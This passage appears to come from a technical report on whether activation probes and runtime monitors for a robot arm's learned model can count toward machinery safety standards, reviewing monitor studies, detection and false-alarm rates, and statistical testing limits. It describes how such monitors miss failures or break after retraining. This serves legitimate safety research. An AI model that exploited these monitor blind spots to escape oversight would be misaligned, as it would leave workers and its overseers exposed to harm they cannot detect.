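A test counts toward DC only if the machine reaches a safe state before anyone gets hurt. In Category 2, this requires a second way to cut the power, because the fault may be in the contactor that normally does it. If the contacts have welded together, another signal to open won't separate them. Hauke and colleagues also advise against relying on people to start tests by hand, because they often skip them for convenience or under time pressure.

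With only one channel, a test comes too late if someone needs the safety function between the fault and the test. Category 2 therefore requires at least 100 tests for every demand on the function. At that ratio, only about one fault in 200 is followed by a demand before the next test. In exceptional cases the standard accepts 25 tests per demand, which raises the failure frequency by up to about 10%.

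In the earlier example, the arm heads for a person every 5 hours on average. At 100 tests per demand, the computer would have to test itself every 3 minutes, or every 12 minutes at the exceptional ratio. A memory test can easily run that often, but a contactor has to open to be tested, and at 20 openings an hour it would wear too fast for PL d. Frequent false alarms would have the same effect.

The standard also allows the test to take place at the moment of the demand, provided that the system can detect the fault and stop the machine before the hazard reaches someone. The arm could check the contactor whenever it has to open, and cut the power by a second route if the contactor stays closed. Hauke and colleagues add that continuous monitoring, such as a circuit that detects overvoltage, always meets the test-rate condition if the machine reaches a safe state fast enough.

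Two-channel systems need far fewer tests, because people are in danger only if the second channel fails before a test has found the fault in the first. Electric drives that can't run a test without interrupting work must be tested at least once a year for PL d in Category 3 and once a day for PL e in Category 4. Electronics that can test themselves without interrupting work usually do so at least once a shift in Category 3 and once an hour in Category 4.

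The test equipment can also fail, so Category 2 limits its dangerous failure rate to at most twice that of the channel it monitors. Categories 3 and 4 set no such limit, because the function is lost only if the test equipment and both channels all fail.

Category 2 also restricts where the test equipment can be. Parts that collect signals may sit inside the channel, but the part that evaluates them must be outside, for example in a separate watchdog (a device that steps in when a computer stops responding correctly). Hauke and colleagues rule out test equipment that consists only of software and triggers the shutdown through a software-generated signal. A probe that ran as a program on the arm's main computer and requested the stop from there would probably break this rule, whereas one on its own controller might pass. The signals should also contain enough information for the evaluation,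 for example by being analogue or changing continually.

IEC 61508 is less explicit about test equipment. Analog Devices notes that manufacturers must state the failure rate of their diagnostics, but finds little guidance on how reliable the diagnostics must be. Diagnostics can also become safety-related, because the separation condition and the 10⁻⁵ limit for ordinary control systems apply to them too.

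IEC 62061 has clearer rules. Clause 7.4.4 of the 2021 edition treats diagnostics as separate functions with their own requirements for avoiding systematic failures. According to Analog Devices, a diagnostic must either match the safety function's PFH and its grade of protection against systematic failures, or be tested every two years, assuming the whole system gets a full manual test every ten years.

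A rough calculation shows why that test matters. A channel with a λD of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a DC of 99% has 10⁻⁸ undetected dangerous failures per hour while its test equipment works. If the test equipment fails silently, every dangerous failure goes undetected and the rate is a hundred times higher. If the test equipment fails this way at the highest rate Category 2 allows, 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and nobody checks it during the 20-year service life that ISO 13849-1 assumes, it will be out of action for about 16% of that time on average. The undetected rate will then average 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the PL d band, although the DC alone would suggest PL e. Checking the test equipment every two years, and repairing it if necessary, reduces the average to 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

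## What have activation monitors detected in tests?

To get credit for the warehouse arm's probe, a manufacturer would need to know its miss rate, its false-alarm rate and how early its alarms come. In the closest tests, researchers in robotics laboratories ran vision-language-action models on robot arms and in simulators. They counted a run as failed only if the robot didn't finish its task, for instance because it dropped a pot. Hitting a bystander would not have counted as a failure if the robot still finished the task.

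### Corrupted memory

The simplest activation monitor is a range check. Engineers run the training data through the trained network and record the lowest and highest value each activation reaches. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm whenever an activation leaves its range.

A flipped memory bit can cause this. Suppose a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. If the highest bit of the exponent flips, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the activations that depend on it will probably leave their ranges. If the lowest bit of the number flips, the weight changes by one part in eight million. A range check won't detect this change, but the arm's movement will hardly change. ISO/IEC TR 5469 notes that neural networks are fairly insensitive to such soft errors, which corrupt data without damaging the hardware.

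The difficult cases lie in between. Flipping the lowest bit of the exponent doubles the weight to 1.0, which could alter an action while every activation stays within its range. Only fault injection would show how often this happens in a particular model. The robot studies of 2025 and 2026 didn't test for it. They looked for failed tasks, so their detection rates mostly describe mistakes of the network itself, which are systematic failures. (Whether such rates can count as diagnostic coverage is a separate question.)

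### Unfamiliar inputs and misread images

Range checks and similar monitors can also detect inputs unlike the training data. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduced each activation in one layer to a single bit, 1 if it was above zero and 0 otherwise, so activations of (2.1, 0, 0.4, 0) become the pattern 1010. They stored the patterns of all correctly classified training images, sorted by class. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if an image's pattern isn't among those stored for the class the network assigns it. A setting called γ is the number of bits by which a new pattern may differ from a stored one without raising an alarm.

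They tested this on a network that reads handwritten digits, monitoring 40 neurons near the output. The network misread 119 of every 10,000 test images. The following figures come from the percentages they published:

| γ | Alarms per 10,000 images | Alarms for misread digits | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 31% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 63% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 84% | 0.4% |

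Cheng and colleagues emphasise that at γ = 2 the monitor rarely raised an alarm and that nearly a third of its alarms were for misread images. An alarm was therefore informative, since only about 1% of all images were misread. But the monitor missed 84% of the errors, so the absence of an alarm was little evidence that an image had been read correctly. On German traffic signs, a monitor for the stop sign alone raised an alarm for 4.6% of images at γ = 3, and 55% of those alarms were for misclassified signs.

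These test images resembled the training images. When Cheng ran such a monitor on a laboratory race track, where a network steered using camera images, small changes in lighting caused more false alarms than expected. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) therefore calculated how far each activation could move if the training input changed by up to a chosen amount, and stored that whole interval instead of a single value. The resulting monitor provably never raises an alarm for an input within that distance of a training example.

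On the track, this cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. At ten checks a second, that would still be 45 false alarms an hour. The monitor continued to detect darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, although Cheng gives no detection rates. The proof puts a limit on false alarms but not on misses. Some versions had no false alarms but hardly raised any warnings.

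Range checks miss some inputs partly because they cover a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with two activations and five training points, three at the upper left of a graph and two at the lower right. A single box around all five also includes the empty upper right corner, so a new input that lands there raises no alarm. Two smaller boxes, one around each group, cover only 7 of the 25 cells in a grid laid over the large box. Wu and colleagues also draw boxes around the activations of inputs that the network got wrong. If a new input falls into both kinds of box, the monitor reports uncertainty.

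### Probes that predict robot failures

A robot that takes instructions in plain language constantly meets new objects and tasks, so unfamiliarity is a poor sign of danger. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a probe to detect failures. The team ran several vision-language-action models on a range of tasks, saved the last layer's activations, and labelled each run as a success or a failure. One version of the probe, SAFE-MLP, scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. The other, SAFE-LSTM, is a small recurrent network that retains information from earlier moments. Each takes less than a millisecond per step.

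The researchers held back some tasks from training to test the probe on them. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1. Averaged over four combinations of model and simulator, SAFE-MLP scored 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones. A monitor that measured the distance to stored activations, taking their spread into account, scored 0.80 on familiar tasks but 0.67 on new ones.

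SAFE didn't always beat monitors that use only the robot's planned actions. On new tasks with two of the models, the best results came from methods that generate ten alternative plans and measure how much they differ from each other or from the previous plan. But generating ten plans slowed those models by factors of 1.5 and 2.2, a serious drawback on a real robot.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, compared monitors by what they read. They used a single model, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, in simulation. The table shows the AUROC for whole runs:

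| Monitor | What it reads | All tasks in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect, image version | Camera images | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| ACE | Spread of planned actions | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| FAIL-Detect, activation version | Activations, for novelty | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| SAFE-MLP | Activations, for signs of failure | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Progress probe | Activations, for progress | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Using activations did not by itself make a monitor robust. The two versions of FAIL-Detect measure novelty, one in images and the other in activations, and both performed poorly on new tasks. The probes for failure or progress still performed well, as did ACE, which does not use activations.

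### Results on real arms

Gu and colleagues also tested SAFE on a Franka arm, with 60 runs of each of 13 tasks. SAFE-MLP did best, but later tests on other arms show how much the results can vary. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, argue that SAFE's training mislabels many moments, because a run that ends in failure usually starts normally. They train their probe, Hide-and-Seek, to give each failed run a higher peak score than any successful run, and to keep scores lower before the sharpest jump than after it. The probe infers when the failure began without needing a label for that moment.

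They tested it on an xArm 6 controlled by π0.5. Their measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm:

| Monitor | Cube tasks, familiar | Cube tasks, new | Kitchen tasks, familiar | Kitchen tasks, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to stored activations | 68% | 68% | 78% | 63% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 72% | 71% | 85% | 60% |
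| SAFE-MLP | 99% | 80% | 78% | 88% |
| Hide-and-Seek | 97% | 91% | 97% | 97% |

SAFE-MLP's miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to 1.6% on the familiar tasks in the first column, but to 41% on new cube tasks. Testing it only on familiar tasks would not have revealed this increase. Hide-and-Seek's performance changed much less on the real arm, though in one simulated benchmark it fell from 86% on familiar tasks to 71% on new ones.

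The thresholds in these tests allowed many false alarms. Park and colleagues set them by conformal prediction, which uses the scores of successful runs to choose a threshold that at most a given share of future successful runs will cross. This guarantee holds only if future runs resemble the earlier ones, and it doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. The team averaged its results over target shares of 15%, 20% and 25%. If the warehouse arm picked 120 items an hour, those targets would allow 18 to 30 false alarms an hour.

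Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, used a stricter target of 5% and trained without any failed runs. One half of their monitor measures how far the last layer's activations are from those in the training data. The other half compares successive plans. The model plans several movements ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap, and a robot in trouble often keeps changing its mind. The monitor raises an alarm if either half does. They tested it with π0.5 and a smaller model, X-VLA, on six real tasks with about 80 runs each. These are some of the results:

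| Task and model | Miss rate, activations only | Miss rate, plans only | Miss rate, both | Successful runs with a false alarm, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, X-VLA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 4% | 60% | 4% | 7% |
| Stack T, π0.5 | 47% | 65% | 34% | 0% |
| Mixer, π0.5 | 76% | 83% | 67% | 0% |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 97% | 18% | 18% | 14% |
| Kitchen, π0.5 | 99% | 11% | 11% | 12% |

On the same kitchen task, the activation half caught every failure of one model and 1% of the failures of the other. The gap is partly because Seligmann and colleagues set each threshold from only 20 successful runs. With a 5% target, the usual conformal rule then sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, and a single unusual run can raise it so far that the monitor rarely responds. They acknowledge this problem.

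But it can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appeared in a large simulated benchmark with deliberately altered scenes. There the activation half caught all of X-VLA's failures in each of four groups of tasks, but only 20% to 44% of π0.5's. A manufacturer therefore couldn't apply a miss rate measured on one model to another, and a new version of the same model would presumably need its own test.

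The activation half of the monitor tends to respond earlier and is good at detecting when a robot repeats the same futile movement, while the plan half detects jerky, erratic behaviour. Both can miss a robot that confidently does the wrong thing, such as ignoring its instructions or stopping when it shouldn't. Seligmann and colleagues warn that safety around people can't depend on their monitor's predictions alone, because neither it nor the methods they compared it with offer any formal guarantee.

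None of the five robot studies reports a test on a production machine or an assessment against a machinery safety standard.

### How early do the alarms come?

The progress probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues is a linear probe like the one on the warehouse arm, but it estimates how much of the task is left. In training, each moment of a successful run gets the label 1 − t/T, where t is the time so far and T is the length of the run. The monitor then compares the probe's estimate with the fraction that would be left in an average successful run. If that run takes 20 seconds, 40% of the task should be left after 12 seconds. An estimate of 70% would put the robot 30 percentage points behind, and the monitor raises an alarm if this gap exceeds its threshold.

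The method needs no failed runs for training, which is an advantage when failures are dangerous or expensive to collect. But it would not be expected to react if the arm swung towards a person while the task was going to plan.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how many failures each monitor had caught at different points in a run, with thresholds that gave false alarms in 5% of successful runs. They used 300 failed and 300 successful runs in simulation. Robometer is a separate model with 4 billion parameters that judges progress from video, here after further training on the same tasks:

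| Monitor | Caught by halfway | Caught by three quarters | Caught by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE-MLP | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Even at the end of the run, the miss rates were between 23% and 36%. The progress probe had a miss rate of 36% but an AUROC of 0.91 on the same simulated runs. The AUROC looks much better because it averages over all possible thresholds, including ones with too many false alarms to be usable. A 5% false-alarm rate is also high, since at 120 picks an hour it would stop the warehouse arm unnecessarily six times an hour.

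The probes' clear advantage over Robometer was speed. Robometer needed about 0.55 seconds per judgement, longer than the half second the warehouse arm has to detect the danger and stop moving. The progress probe needed 0.026 milliseconds. In a similar comparison, Park and colleagues found that a general-purpose vision-language model took 2.3 seconds per step and had a balanced accuracy of 71%, compared with 84% for their probe.

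On a real Franka arm, the progress probe's results depended heavily on the task. Its AUROC for individual moments was 0.92 when the arm moved an open bag of candy, but 0.26 when it poured coffee beans. A value below 0.5 means failed moments usually got lower scores than successful ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that a few spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations. Oddly, the AUROC for pouring beans was 0.84 when they left that task out of the training. With only 20 runs per task, neither figure is very reliable.

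Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) report the best results in simulation in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a large dictionary. They named a feature, for example "gripper closing next", only if the name was accurate on recordings not used to choose the name. A linear monitor then tracks which named features are on, how long they have been on and how often they switch. When it raises an alarm, it can list the features that contributed most.

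One study tested π0.5 on four simulated tasks, with objects moved and turned until about 30% of attempts failed. A monitor that used named features caught 99% of the failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A monitor that read all the activations directly caught 95%, with 6% false alarms. After a failure began, the first monitor took a median of 10 steps to raise an alarm, and the second took 25.

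An alarm that comes after a failure has begun may be too late for a protective stop, particularly if the failure is the collision itself. In tests with another model, OpenVLA, only 7% to 21% of the alarms from one version of the monitor came before the failure began. Ahmed and colleagues count this low share in the monitor's favour, because an alarm during normal operation may reflect some irrelevant difference between runs. That makes sense for a monitor meant to explain failures, but a manufacturer who wanted to prevent injuries would need alarms that come before the failure begins.

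The monitor responded 10 to 28 steps after a failure began, faster than a simple timer that raised an alarm once an attempt took longer than 95% of successful ones, which responded after 49 to 158 steps. Any monitor of this kind should beat such a timer, since failed runs often last longer than successful ones.

On a real Franka arm, the main version's AUROC dropped sharply, to 0.70 for putting a pot and its lid on a stove and 0.60 for stacking cups. With so few attempts, neither result was clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the drop to the recordings, which contained little failure to learn from because an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong.

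A better version caught 8 of 11 stove failures with one false alarm, typically two seconds before the operator stepped in, or roughly when the failure began. Its miss rate was 27%, but with only 11 failures the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 61%. On the cups, it caught every failure involving the second cup but none involving the first, because the first-cup attempts ended before reaching any state it had learned to recognise.

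Monitors that never look inside a model can also do very well, but their performance, like that of probes, depends on the model they monitor. Sentinel combines a check on planned actions, called STAC, with a vision-language model that watches the video. According to the thesis *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), it detected over 97% of unknown failures in robots run by diffusion policies, an older and smaller type of learned controller. Bhardwaj and colleagues applied STAC alone to π0.5 and got an AUROC of 0.48, which is no better than guessing. In simulations by Seligmann and colleagues, STAC separated X-VLA's failures from its successes almost perfectly but did poorly with π0.5.

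### Probes on language models

Developers of language models use probes to recognise harmful requests and conversations, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, rather than to predict the model's mistakes. This work still shows how probes perform outside the laboratory, on real traffic.

The main attraction of probes is their low cost. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a case study on Google's models, explains that checking every conversation with a second language model about as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed, so the only extra cost is running the probe itself.

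The study also found that probes are fragile when the data change. Probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to the long ones common in production, so the researchers investigated four techniques for handling such changes. The warehouse arm could have a comparable problem if its builders trained the probe on single picks in a test hall and the robot then worked long shifts in crowded aisles.

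*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) compares probes with monitors that read text. A text monitor can be precise and can hold back an answer or action until the check is complete, but frequent checks add cost and delay. A probe can score every word fragment as the model produces it and flag harm mid-answer. But to run the probe continuously at an acceptable cost, developers have to build it into the software that runs the model.

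A small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of what came before, was more accurate than the usual linear probe. Its training data was a large collection of long recordings of AI agents at work, some from real use and some from an automated attacker. SAFE-LSTM and Hide-and-Seek use the same kind of memory on robots.

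## Can a probe's detection rate count as diagnostic coverage?

Suppose the warehouse arm's builders test their probe and find that it catches 90% of the model's dangerous errors in time. The manufacturer wants to report that 90% as diagnostic coverage (DC), which would put it in the medium band of ISO 13849-1. A detection rate could count as DC for faults in the computer's hardware, given the right experiments. It probably can't for the network's own mistakes, although the figure might support a different kind of claim.

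### The argument against

Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the detected share of a hardware failure rate. When the network overlooks a crouching worker, no hardware has failed. The mistake is systematic, and the standards' calculation includes no rate for systematic failures, so DC can't be calculated for it.

Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that failure statistics work for mechanical parts because parts corrode, wear out and vary in manufacture, whereas software does none of these things. They give the example of a program that counts its own runs and produces a wrong result when the counter overflows. It works 65,535 times in a row and fails on the next run, when an observer would be most confident in it. They add that the aviation software standard DO-178C doesn't let engineers derive failure rates from the level of rigour used to develop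 the software.

A trained network is just as fixed, so a probe that misses the crouching worker once will normally miss that scene every time.

Ordinary diagnostics also miss some kinds of fault entirely. The tests on the arm's camera never detect a lens that has slipped out of focus, yet the camera can still have a DC of 90%. DC and a probe's detection rate are both averages over kinds of problem, weighted by how often each kind occurs. The camera's weights are component failure rates, which engineers can look up and which are roughly similar across warehouses. The probe's weights depend on how often people crouch, reach or step out from behind a shelf near the arm, which varies by customer.

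### The argument for

In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accepted that software is simply correct or incorrect, but pointed out that its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its errors do too. If a fixed share p of inputs triggers an error and K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of at least one error in t hours is

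P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes the same idea with a function that equals 1 for every input the program handles correctly and 0 for every other input. The function never changes, so the failures are systematic, and the probability comes entirely from which input arrives next.

On this view, the network's dangerous errors do have a rate, and the probe detects a share of them:

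rate of undetected errors = (1 − detection rate) × rate of dangerous errors

A probe's detection rate has the same form as diagnostic coverage (DC). IEC 61508 also offers some support because, as Ladkin and Littlewood explain, it defines safety integrity as a probability and includes systematic software failures. Annex D of IEC 61508-7 gives guidelines for estimating the failure probability of existing software from its operating history. But the annex is only informative, and the standard recommends software development methods without requiring anyone to demonstrate a failure probability.

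TR 5469 says in clause 10.2.5 that testing can't establish a hard upper bound on a learned system's error rate, but can give a confidence interval for it over a stated distribution of inputs. The test data must be sufficiently similar to the data the system will receive in use.

A well-known precedent is the software-based primary protection system of the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B, which had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. According to Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies to Daniels and Tudor that their examples do not meet the conditions for such a statistical calculation.

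It seems that a network's mistakes can have a rate, but a manufacturer who relies on this argument has to accept that error rate along with the probe's detection percentage. Suppose the model makes one dangerous error every 100 hours, or 10⁻² per hour. With 90% detection, 10⁻³ per hour remain undetected, a thousand times the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶. Even 99% detection leaves the arm at a hundred times the limit. The 90% looks useful only if the manufacturer applies it to the computer's hardware failure rate, which is far lower, but the probe's test didn't measure detection of hardware failures.

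### A precedent in safety sensors

Sensors that detect people have a similar problem. A laser scanner can miss someone in dusty air even when all its electronics are working. IEC TS 62998-1 (2019), a technical specification for sensors that protect people, deals with such misses separately from hardware failures. It applies where no standard for the particular type of sensor has all the necessary provisions.

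The specification sorts sensors into performance classes that correspond to levels such as PL and SIL. For sensors that face frequent demands, it sets a minimum coverage probability (roughly, the probability that a measurement lies within its stated uncertainty) or decision probability (roughly, the probability that a yes-or-no decision is right). It also limits how often environmental interference may cause a loss of detection. IEC TS 62998-3 (2023) gives guidance on sensor technologies and on the algorithms that turn measurements into decisions. A draft European standard with the same number as the specification, prEN IEC 62998-1, appeared in 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Varnost strojev* (2026).

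Machinery practice already uses statistical performance figures, but reports them separately from diagnostic coverage. A manufacturer could try to present the camera, the network's early layers and the probe together as a sensor with a tested decision probability.

How well this would work depends on what the probe predicts. The specification requires developers to specify the classes of object the sensor detects and their physical properties, and it even has an annex on the body sizes of children. Developers could do this for a probe that reports "someone is within reach", because a person has a size and a shape. It is hard to see what they would specify for a probe that reports "the model is about to make a mistake", since a mistake has no physical properties. The probe that reports people within reach would also be a detector, and the manufacturer would be claiming a safety function for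 it without mentioning diagnostic coverage.

### Hardware faults

For random hardware failures, the definition of DC is no obstacle, and the manufacturer could measure the probe's coverage by fault injection. TR 5469 suggests altering individual weights as a stand-in for faults in the underlying hardware. For the arm, the experiment could go as follows:

1. Run the healthy model on a large set of simulated scenes and record its movements.
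2. Flip a bit in a weight or a processor register and run the same scenes again.
3. Keep only the faults that send the arm into a person's space when the healthy model would have stayed out.
4. Count the share of these for which the probe raises an alarm in time, weighting each type of fault by how often it occurs in service.

Most of the work would be in the third step, because neural networks tolerate most flipped bits. If one injected fault in 1,000 were dangerous, the engineers would need about 300,000 injections to collect 300 dangerous faults. A simulator could plausibly run that many, and the share of dangerous faults detected would be a DC in the standards' sense.

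A probe's diagnostic coverage of hardware faults might not be high. A fault in a layer after the one the probe reads doesn't change the probe's input, at least until the arm has moved and the camera image changes. A probe trained on the healthy model's mistakes also wouldn't necessarily recognise corrupted activations. For memory faults, a checksum over the stored weights is simpler and detects any single flipped bit, including those that barely affect the activations. The probe would be more useful for faults in the processor's arithmetic, which the checksum can't detect.

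### How many errors does a test need?

Even if a probe's detection rate for model errors isn't diagnostic coverage, a manufacturer who cites it has to support it with evidence. If the true detection rate were only 90%, the probability of catching 29 independent errors in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. A manufacturer whose probe catches 29 out of 29 errors can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that it detects at least 90% of such errors.

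| Detection rate to show | Errors needed with no misses | Errors needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers are surprisingly small. If the model makes a dangerous error every 5 hours, one arm would produce 299 in about 1,500 hours, and ten arms running continuously would take less than a week.

Passing is harder than the table suggests. A probe with a true detection rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of catching 29 errors in a row, and even one with a rate of 99% fails a quarter of the time. The builders can't repeat the test until the probe passes, because a poor probe would also pass eventually. They have to choose the number of errors and the permitted misses before testing.

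In the arm's own test, the probe caught 180 of 200 errors, which shows a detection rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence. To show a rate of at least 90% with the same confidence, it would have had to miss no more than 12 of the 200. The best probe in the simulated comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues caught 77% of failed runs. A probe with that detection rate would have about one chance in 2,000 of catching 29 failed runs in a row.

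### Are the test errors like the real ones?

All of these numbers apply to the warehouse only if the errors in the test are a fair sample of the errors there. Suppose a probe catches 99% of the errors that involve people walking past the arm but only 50% of those that involve people crouching. If crouching accounts for 5% of the errors in the test, the probe scores 97%. In a warehouse with low shelves, where crouching accounts for 40%, the same probe would catch 79%. More testing with the original mixture would only make the builders more confident in the 97%, which is wrong for this warehouse. TR 5469 warns that a single metric can hide safety problems in this way, and recommends checking that the test data cover every scenario from the hazard analysis and all reasonable variations of it.

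Ladkin and Littlewood are much stricter, arguing that inputs in future use must have the same distribution as the test inputs because a single difference can be decisive. Some software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The software may never have entered this mode in past use, so it will fail despite its excellent record if a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination. In another case they describe, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

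Taken literally, the requirement for an identical distribution would rule out almost any statistical claim for a mobile robot, since no two warehouses are the same. TR 5469's "sufficiently similar" is more practical, but the assessor must decide what is similar enough. A convincing argument for the arm would probably need test data from each type of warehouse and limits in the manual on where customers may use the robot.

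The errors also have to be independent. Errors in thirty frames of the same worker at the same shelf are closer to one independent error than to thirty. Software that remembers earlier inputs raises a related problem, which Ladkin and Littlewood solve by treating everything between two resets as one input. If a recurrent probe clears its memory after every pick, each pick can count as one trial.

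The testers must also notice every failure. If the model steers the arm through the space where a worker's head was a second earlier, nobody is hurt, and the event may go unrecorded unless the probe raised an alarm. When missed errors are left out of the statistics, the measured detection rate will be too high. The builders would need a separate tracking system to record every intrusion, whether or not the probe responded.

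A fair sample of dangerous errors is harder to collect from a better model because it makes fewer of them. If a single arm made one dangerous error every 100 hours, it would have to run continuously for 3.4 years to produce 299. At 2 × 10⁻⁶ errors per hour, it would need about 17,000 years. The builders would then have to provoke errors with odd lighting, staged movements or simulated scenes. TR 5469 encourages developers to include more of the rare, high-impact events than would occur naturally. But errors that engineers know how to provoke may be easier to detect than the ones nobody thought of.

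### Testing up to the PL d limit

The manufacturer could also test the whole arm, including its model and probe, against the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, without using the detection rate. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, this takes about 3 million failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or about 340 years for one arm running continuously. A fleet of 1,000 arms could accumulate those hours in 125 days. The table in Annex D, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, gives ten times as many hours for SIL 2 because it uses the strict end of the SIL 2 band, 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

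Splitting the problem into two parts doesn't avoid this. If the arm makes a dangerous error every 100 hours, the probe may miss at most one in 10,000. Showing that takes about 30,000 errors without a miss, which the arm would need 3 million hours to make. The manufacturer can save time only by provoking errors faster than they occur naturally, and the result then depends again on the provoked errors being representative.

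Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot demonstrate software failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, though they are often cited as saying it cannot demonstrate software reliability at all. They calculate that a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission would run for more than a million years on average before failing. The PL d limit is in the range they call moderate reliability, where testing is expensive but possible.

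Fixing faults during the test doesn't shorten it much. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analysed failures of a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. After 40 failures, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less.

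Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that, for someone with no other evidence, a system that has run for a given number of hours without failure has an even chance of running at least as long again before it fails. A probe test of 1,000 hours without an accident is therefore weak evidence about the next 10,000 hours, let alone the next million. Evidence about the design can add confidence, but they doubt that it can make up a difference of several orders of magnitude.

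Fleet hours are also limited because, as Daniels and Tudor argue, running a million copies of a program for an hour each doesn't show that it will run for two hours. Testing the arms for 125 days might not include the Christmas rush or low winter sun through the loading doors.

### The price in false stops

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a probe that always raises an alarm detects every error. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the probe would raise 36 false alarms an hour. If each one stopped the arm for 30 seconds, the arm would stand still for 18 minutes for every hour of work. With a real error every 5 hours, there would be 180 false alarms for each error, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

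To see how many more errors the probe would miss with a higher threshold, suppose its scores follow two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for harmless moments and 4 for dangerous errors. Such a probe would be excellent, with an AUROC of 0.998.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 360 an hour | 5% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 36 an hour | 18% |
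| 4.50 | 0.00035% | 1 per eight-hour shift | 69% |

At one false alarm per shift, which a warehouse might accept, the probe misses more than two thirds of the errors. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but any probe that decides ten times a second needs an extremely low false-alarm rate per score.

A common remedy is to stop the arm only after several high scores in a row. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, two in a row would occur only once in about 28 hours. But a shadow that confuses the probe in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. Suppose each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 36 alarms an hour then merge into 18 stops, and the rule reduces them much more slowly:

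| High scores needed in a row | Stops per hour, independent frames | Stops per hour, 50% chance of continuing | Longest time to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 18 | 0.5 seconds |
| 2 | 0.036 | 9 | 0.6 seconds |
| 3 | 0.000036 | 4.5 | 0.7 seconds |

Each extra frame adds 0.1 seconds to the 0.5 seconds the arm needs to stop. Someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers another 32 centimetres while the probe waits for two more scores. Errors that the probe used to catch with 0.6 seconds left would now count as misses, as would errors whose scores dip below the threshold for a single frame. The builders therefore have to measure the miss rate with the complete stopping rule in place. They also have to measure the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, because rates from different thresholds don't describe any probe the customer could run.

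### What happens when the model changes?

Daniels and Tudor say that a statistical result is valid only for the software version tested, on the same hardware. After any change, testing must start again unless the developers can justify keeping the old data. For a conventional program, developers might show that a patch affects only the display. Retraining a network can change millions of weights at once, and TR 5469 notes that training data added to reduce one risk can also affect the measures against other risks.

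Another problem is that a probe's weights fit only one arrangement of activations. The earlier example had activations **h** = (2, −1, 0.5), weights **w** = (0.8, 0.4, −1) and b = −0.3, which gave a score of 0.4 and stopped the arm. Suppose the first two activations swap places in a new version of the model, and the next layer's weights swap to match. The model behaves exactly as before, but the activations are now (−1, 2, 0.5) and the score is −0.8, so the arm doesn't stop. Ordinary retraining shifts activations less neatly, but the probe can't adjust to those shifts either.

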